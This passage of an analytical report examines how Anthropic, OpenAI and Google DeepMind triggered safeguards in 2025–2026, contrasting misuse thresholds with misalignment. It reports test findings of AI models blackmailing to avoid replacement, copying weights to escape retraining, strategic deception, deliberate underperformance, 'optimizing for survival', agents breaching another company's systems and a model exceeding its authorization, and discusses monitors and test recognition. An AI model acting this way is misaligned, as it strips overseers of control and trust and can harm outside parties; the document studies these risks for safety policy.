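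People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies in his post that the company could always revise the policy and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He accepts, though, that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

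GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and it adds that the clause about competitors had always made the commitment conditional. On balance, it prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable judgement about the policy, but it weakens the case for citing the old pledge as a pause commitment that could have worked.

### GPT-6 Astra and a more expensive precaution

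OpenAI faced a harder version of the decision in August 2026, with a model called Astra. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. A model meets this threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
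- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and it compared the decision with its preparations for High capability in biology in 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required a slowdown in development. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development when a model has reached Critical, so OpenAI was applying part of that requirement to a model that only might have reached it.

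The effect of the threshold is hard to isolate because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had compromised systems at the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved in that incident.

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
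| Pause of Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Work resumed as it met the requirements; much was still paused on 18 August |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Restarted on 28 August |
| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools | Possible Critical capability | Became part of the safeguards for release |

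OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference computing it covered (the computing used to run the models). These are OpenAI's own accounts, but they describe a much larger burden than that of a biology filter. The clearest example of a pause in training, however, followed an incident that had already harmed another company, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an accident than of a trigger that takes effect in advance.

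On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold." This was a finding rather than another precaution, so it counts as a confirmed crossing. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated without qualification that the model met the threshold.

The evidence was much more direct than any developer had for biological weapons. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on a public benchmark of software flaws, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of those flaws may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra also did far better than its predecessor on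 that one.

OpenAI's finding is its own assessment and still involves some extrapolation, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the company's main published examples are one browser and one operating system. But OpenAI used the same definition in August and September, which Google DeepMind did not do for Deep Think. If OpenAI's assessment is right, its August decision was correct and came 25 days before confirmation.

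OpenAI's activation for Astra was not ahead of the evidence, because strong test results had prompted it. The remaining doubts were resolved quickly, probably in large part because they concerned computer attacks, which testers can check by running them. Finding out whether novices can produce a pathogen takes a long laboratory study, and more than sixteen months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, nobody had settled the corresponding question about Claude Opus 4. A developer should not expect its doubts about biology to be resolved as quickly as those about Astra.

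OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

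Astra therefore gives the claim about pauses some support that the 2025 cases could not provide. OpenAI stopped part of its work on an important model because it could not rule out a danger, and accepted delays while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI knew which security requirements would let the work resume, and it released the model within four weeks of announcing its doubts. The pause that Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might require could have lasted years, with no comparable list of things to fix.

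## Why the activations of 2025 concerned misuse and not misalignment

All four activations of 2025 concerned misuse, even though Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 would often attempt blackmail in a staged test. Part of the reason is that the companies' policies had almost no provisions for activating safeguards in response to misaligned conduct.

### What Anthropic found in its tests of Claude Opus 4

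Anthropic called its alignment assessment of Opus 4 a pilot. Its researchers looked for hidden goals, deception and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities in both the final model and snapshots from earlier in training.

The blackmail test was set at a fictional company, where Opus 4 learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals and left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. Earlier models attempted blackmail less often.

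The 84% figure comes from one scenario that the researchers built to provoke extreme behaviour, so it is little guide to how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit from the final model, though more common than in earlier models. The model also nearly always described its actions openly.

Other tests examined whether Opus 4 would try to escape. In a few fictional scenarios, it copied its weights to an outside server when it was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes. It was much more likely to continue an escape that it appeared to have already begun. Anthropic added training against continuing an escape only very late, so the released model still largely behaved this way. The company relied on its security to stop a real attempt, and on evidence that its models rarely start one.

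Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the harshest judgement. It found that an early snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and it advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even inside the company.

Anthropic largely blamed a fault that it later fixed. The early snapshots obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up the model for a task, and most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally omitted the only dataset with harmful system prompts from training. It restored the data, made several other changes, and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it based that conclusion on similar scenarios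 of its own.

Anthropic did not consider these findings a major new risk. It had seen no consistent misaligned aims in Opus 4, which generally preferred safe behaviour and was bad at pursuing misaligned aims on its own. Anthropic acknowledged that the risk might be somewhat higher, because Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessors and people would probably give it more access.

Anthropic therefore responded to troubling conduct by retraining the model. Retraining can be better than a filter because it may remove the behaviour itself. But Anthropic had set no limit in advance on how much misconduct was acceptable, and it alone decided when the model had improved enough.

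### What the policies offered

Under Anthropic's policy, even frequent blackmail attempts by Opus 4 could not have triggered a higher safeguard level, because the capability thresholds measure what a model can do and the deployment standards address misuse. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic mentioned the possibility that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals only as an example of a future risk.

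Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, was the one most closely related to misalignment. A model with that ability could speed up AI progress so much that Anthropic's methods of assessing risk would no longer work. Anthropic also regards the ability as an early sign of broader autonomy, which would let a misaligned model do more damage.

Anthropic promised a written case on misaligned goals for such a model, covering its capabilities, the evidence on its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Conduct like the blackmail would count as evidence on alignment, but only once the model was capable enough to need the case.

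The CBRN activation had already given Opus 4 the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 also requires. If Anthropic had treated the model as having crossed AI R&D-4 too, the only new safeguard would have been the written case. Anthropic would also have had to show that the model was below AI R&D-5, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development, but Opus 4 was far from having that ability.

Google DeepMind's levels for deceptive alignment concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out which actions would serve its goals. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without extra mitigations the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. At the second level, the company cannot rule this out even when an automated monitor reads the model's reasoning. Unlike the company's CBRN level, these definitions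 include the developer's uncertainty, but they still start from the model's abilities.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists. A "tracked" category has capability thresholds and must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
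- People could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI's "tracked" categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Most of the abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous are in its "research" categories. These include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive and copy itself). OpenAI promises to study these abilities and lists potential responses, but it sets no thresholds for them.

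When the framework came out, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that OpenAI should track both long-range autonomy and autonomous replication at the top level. He cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were getting close to replicating themselves.

OpenAI's framework ties misalignment safeguards to one tracked threshold. It requires them for large-scale internal use of a model classified as High in cybersecurity, but no OpenAI model had that classification in 2025.

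| Developer | Threshold with misalignment safeguards | Main safeguard it would have added | Developer's finding in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Written case on misaligned goals | Opus 4 below |
| Google DeepMind | Instrumental reasoning, two levels | Automated monitoring of reasoning at the first level | Deep Think below both |
| OpenAI | High capability in cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below |

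### Abilities the models of 2025 appeared to lack

The most direct explanation for the focus on misuse is that developers could rule out the misalignment thresholds but not the CBRN ones. Anthropic published enough about Opus 4 for outsiders to check this claim.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to rule out AI R&D-4 with an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that cannot do these tasks cannot replace a researcher. On one of the two checkpoint tests, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems, below the cutoff of half. On the other, it had to write an efficient program to find near-duplicate lines in a file, and 15 of its 46 attempts (33%) met the standard, above the cutoff of 20%.

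Anthropic then declared the second test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. It had also tested the model for the full threshold, as the policy required for a model at the checkpoint, so it did not avoid that step by dropping a test the model had just passed, even if the decision looks convenient.

The harder tests gave mostly reassuring results:

- On a set of research tasks like those Anthropic's own staff do, Opus 4 scored 0.355. Any score below 0.6 counted towards ruling out AI R&D-4.
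- On a task that involves making code run faster, it achieved a speedup of more than 70 times, compared with about 16 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It still missed the cutoff on the hardest version.
- In one run, it passed the cutoff for training a simulated four-legged robot, though most runs fell well short.
- Four researchers each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. None of them thought it could replace a junior colleague.

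The first result may understate what Opus 4 can do. Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model, had scored higher on the same research tasks, at 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating, but suspected that it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. Even so, Opus 4 scored almost 0.25 below the cutoff, which leaves plenty of room for error.

The survey is weak evidence by itself. If the four respondents had been a random sample, a result of none out of four would be compatible with up to about 53% of researchers believing that the model could do the job (1 − 0.05^(1/4), the usual 95% limit), which is above Anthropic's cutoff of half of the respondents. But many people at Anthropic used the model in their daily work, and they would probably have noticed if it could replace a colleague.

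Anthropic points out that daily use also makes it hard for a model to hide its research ability. The company and its customers try hard to get good programming and research out of its models, but they make no such effort with weapons work. Anthropic therefore had better grounds for ruling out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4 than the CBRN threshold for Claude Sonnet 4, where it had to rely on one small trial and expert opinion.

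No misalignment threshold triggered safeguards at Anthropic in 2025 because the company required a high level of ability first. A model can blackmail an engineer without being able to do an engineer's job, but Anthropic reasons that a single bad act is rarely a catastrophe. To cause one, a misaligned model would usually need to carry out a long plan reliably and without being noticed, which takes the kind of skill that the threshold measures.

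### Measuring uplift and measuring intentions

An uplift trial may be small and its task artificial, but it comes close to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm. No equivalent test exists for misalignment, because a developer would have to predict how a model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. The model's behavior in tests may also depend heavily on how the testers describe the situation.

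Some of Apollo's tests involved invented firms with names like "SocialMedia Co.", and Anthropic wrote that such artificial details made the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still found the dramatic increase over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. The tests could therefore show that one model behaved worse than another, but not how dangerous either was.

OpenAI explicitly requires a capability to be measurable before tracking it. It applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent because its tests could not settle whether the model had reached the biological threshold. For long-range autonomy, however, the lack of rigorous tests was a reason not to set a threshold at all, so doubt about whether a model had reached one could not trigger safeguards.

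Biological danger was not easy to measure. Ho and Berg had found the biological tests weak, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied heavily on experts' opinions in the summer of 2025. Experts could have given opinions on autonomy too. This weakens a possible defense of OpenAI, that a threshold nobody can measure gives staff no guidance. The difficulty of measurement therefore better explains which dangers OpenAI chose to track than why a company would decline to act on a danger it could not measure.

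### A remedy that permits release

Filters let developers address misuse while continuing to sell their models. They are little help against misalignment, because a model could do harm during ordinary work, for example by planting a flaw in code it was asked to write. A developer can monitor the model, limit its access or train it differently, but none of these measures clearly separates the harmful part of the product from the rest.

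If a developer thinks withholding the model is the only adequate response to a risk, it needs much stronger evidence to act than if a filter would do. A company could therefore reasonably take precautions against misuse but not misalignment, even if it thought the two equally likely.

But this reasoning does not fit Opus 4 well. The missing safeguard was a written case, which takes some staff time and does not stop anyone from using the model. Even a small chance that the model had reached AI R&D-4 would therefore have justified writing one.

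The difficulty in May 2025 was probably that Anthropic had never written such a case. It later produced a trial version, using evidence collected up to 20 August, and finished it on 26 October, five months after the release. If Anthropic had failed to rule out AI R&D-4 in May, it would have had to delay the model or release it without meeting its own condition. The biological filters, by contrast, were ready. Misalignment safeguards were therefore missing partly because of a lack of preparation, which a developer can correct.

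### Models that recognize tests

Behavioural tests are less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic collected 414 simulated conversations with the final version of Opus 4 and used a classifier to search them for comments suggesting that the model had noticed. The classifier found five, compared with seven for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same environments. A model may notice without commenting, so these counts are a minimum.

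Sonnet 4 seemed much better aligned than Opus 4 on the tests that Anthropic ran on both. It may really have been better behaved, or it may have recognized more of the tests. Anthropic did not yet have the data to tell how far a model's comments about being tested meant that it behaved differently in tests than in real use.

Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model could recognize the tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has dangerous aims, and the model then behaves well in every test, as a harmless model always would. If a dangerous model would do so only 10% of the time, the chance that this model is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. If a dangerous model would recognize the tests and behave well 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. A developer that wanted the chance below 2% would reach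 that target only in the first case, even though the test results are the same.

Under a rule-out policy, this weakness should lead to more activations, because the developer can no longer show that the model is safe. It therefore cannot explain why no activations concerned misalignment. The weakness also affects misuse tests. Anthropic considers deliberate underperformance most worrying in CBRN tests, where a model could avoid new restrictions by hiding what it knows. It found no sign that Opus 4 did this strategically, but on one biology test, a version without safety training planned to withhold detail in about 2% of transcripts, apparently because it considered the answers harmful.

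Developers may have avoided a rule-out policy for misaligned aims because no finite set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden aims. A company that promised to pause without that proof could never release a model.

This is a good objection to such a pause but a poor one to monitoring or a written risk assessment, because a company can sustain both for every model. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have come close to being permanent without making its products unsellable. A developer can also set a tolerable level of risk, as it does for CBRN weapons, instead of requiring proof that there is no risk.

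### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic tried this approach in a pilot of its written case, a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company's staff could not agree on a precise probability because they did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough.

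The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or its tracks on such tasks, even when testers asked it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next, although it might still behave badly in rare, isolated cases.

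Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, corruption of later models' training data, escape, and interference with decisions in a major government. For each, it asked how much protection came from the model's weaknesses, its apparent values and the company's monitoring. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would deliberately leak company secrets, but it considered this the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

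METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic gave METR additional documents on how it had ruled out AI R&D-4. METR agreed with the report's assessment of the overall level of risk, though not with every step of the argument. No outside group had assessed Anthropic's May CBRN decision in as much depth.

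The pilot was not a precautionary activation. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4, so its policy did not require the report. But the pilot showed that a company can assess misalignment, have outsiders review the assessment and keep the model on sale without proving that the model has good intentions. This makes the argument that a rule-out trigger for misalignment would be unworkable much weaker.

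The argument relies heavily on what Opus 4 could not do, and it will weaken as models improve. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon subvert some of its assessments and safeguards. It wrote that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. It had already seen warning signs in those two models because they were more aware of being tested.

Ruling out AI R&D-4 also became harder within months. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out this capability level. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached those scores, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. When it ruled out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the automated tests no longer helped, and it again depended on its employees' judgement.

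Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 security and its own sabotage risk report, the two safeguards Anthropic had promised for AI R&D-4. In practice, this was very close to a precautionary activation for misalignment, although Anthropic did not call it one. Formally, it differed from the Opus 4 activation because Anthropic declared Opus 4.6 below the AI R&D-4 threshold, whereas it had said it could not tell whether Opus 4 was below the CBRN weapons threshold.

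In May 2025, when the CBRN scores were unclear, Anthropic counted experts' worries in favour of safeguards. It counted employees' opinions in favour of clearing the model in February 2026, when the research scores were no longer informative. Both decisions may have been right. The employees were best placed to know whether a model could do their jobs, but they also worked for a company with a stake in the answer. The difference between the two decisions mattered less than it would have without the risk report.

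### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed requirement

In November 2025, OpenAI placed its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first launch that the company treated as High in this category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI described the decision as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

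OpenAI had three tests for the skills that a severe attack requires, and it considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. On one test, which simulates complete attacks on a network, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. However, the outside company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

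OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful to distinguish a precaution from a confirmed threshold crossing. Fortune (2026) quotes his post calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A reader who saw only the post would think OpenAI had confirmed the crossing.

OpenAI's framework attached safeguards against misalignment only to this classification. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. The accusation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation could cost a company millions of dollars.

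OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The company had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

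OpenAI's framework lists misalignment protections among the safeguards required for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The condition appears in the neighbouring description of the risk, where OpenAI explained that an autonomous model able to get past OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI's interpretation therefore fits the purpose of the rule, but the Midas Project's is the more natural reading of the requirement itself.

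Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed unwilling to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it beforehand. This is the strongest part of the complaint, because a developer that explains its rule in the same document that announces a model's release cannot easily show that the rule constrained the decision. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

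The dispute also shows that OpenAI treated two uncertainties about the same model differently. It applied the safeguards against misuse without "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but did not apply the safeguards against misalignment because it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy or a tendency to misbehave. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Had it applied the standard it used for cybersecurity, it would have had to ask whether it could rule autonomy out.

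That would have been difficult. OpenAI interpreted the network results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy, and a US government institute found that the model was still making progress on cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model had failed all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which are close to what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. The evidence was mixed, much as it had been for biology in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI activated safeguards.

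OpenAI had a practical reason not to treat autonomy the same way. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for about five months, but it reviewed their actions only afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment might require. It could block dangerous answers to customers with a system modelled on its biology filters, but it had no comparable system for its own staff. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI took the precaution only for the danger it had prepared for.

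OpenAI also stated that its threat analysis identified misuse as the most immediate and important risk at this level of capability. That is plausible, since criminals already attack computer systems and would use a model's help, while no one had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex would attack them on its own initiative. Apollo's testing partly supports this, as it found little covert deception, about as much as in earlier OpenAI models.

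Apollo also found that the model scored 0.88 out of 1 when instructed to sabotage another AI system, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. It sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions, and in some cases its reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do, as Anthropic's case for Opus 4 largely had.

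### Safeguards after observed conduct

OpenAI took its most drastic action against misaligned behaviour after seeing it in internal tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI acted in this case because it had watched the model overstep its limits, whereas the activations of 2025 were based on estimates of what a model might be able to do. OpenAI also withheld the model, which none of the three companies did in the four cases of 2025.

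Anthropic had also seen misconduct in tests but released Opus 4. The two companies' decisions may still be consistent. Opus 4 behaved worst in scenarios designed to provoke it, and Anthropic judged it too unreliable to do serious damage. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI knew that its models could cause real harm outside a test.

It is sensible to treat misuse and misalignment differently, because waiting for signs of misconduct by the model is less reckless than waiting for an attack. A developer cannot watch a future terrorist use its model before release, so it has to act on what the model would make possible. With misalignment, the developer's own employees are among the first people exposed, and they can observe the model at work every day.

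Waiting for misconduct before activating safeguards works only while misbehaviour is visible and its first instances do little damage. Anthropic could count on that for Opus 4, which described its blackmail openly. If a model hid its aims, a developer that waited for misconduct would have no reason to act until the damage was done.
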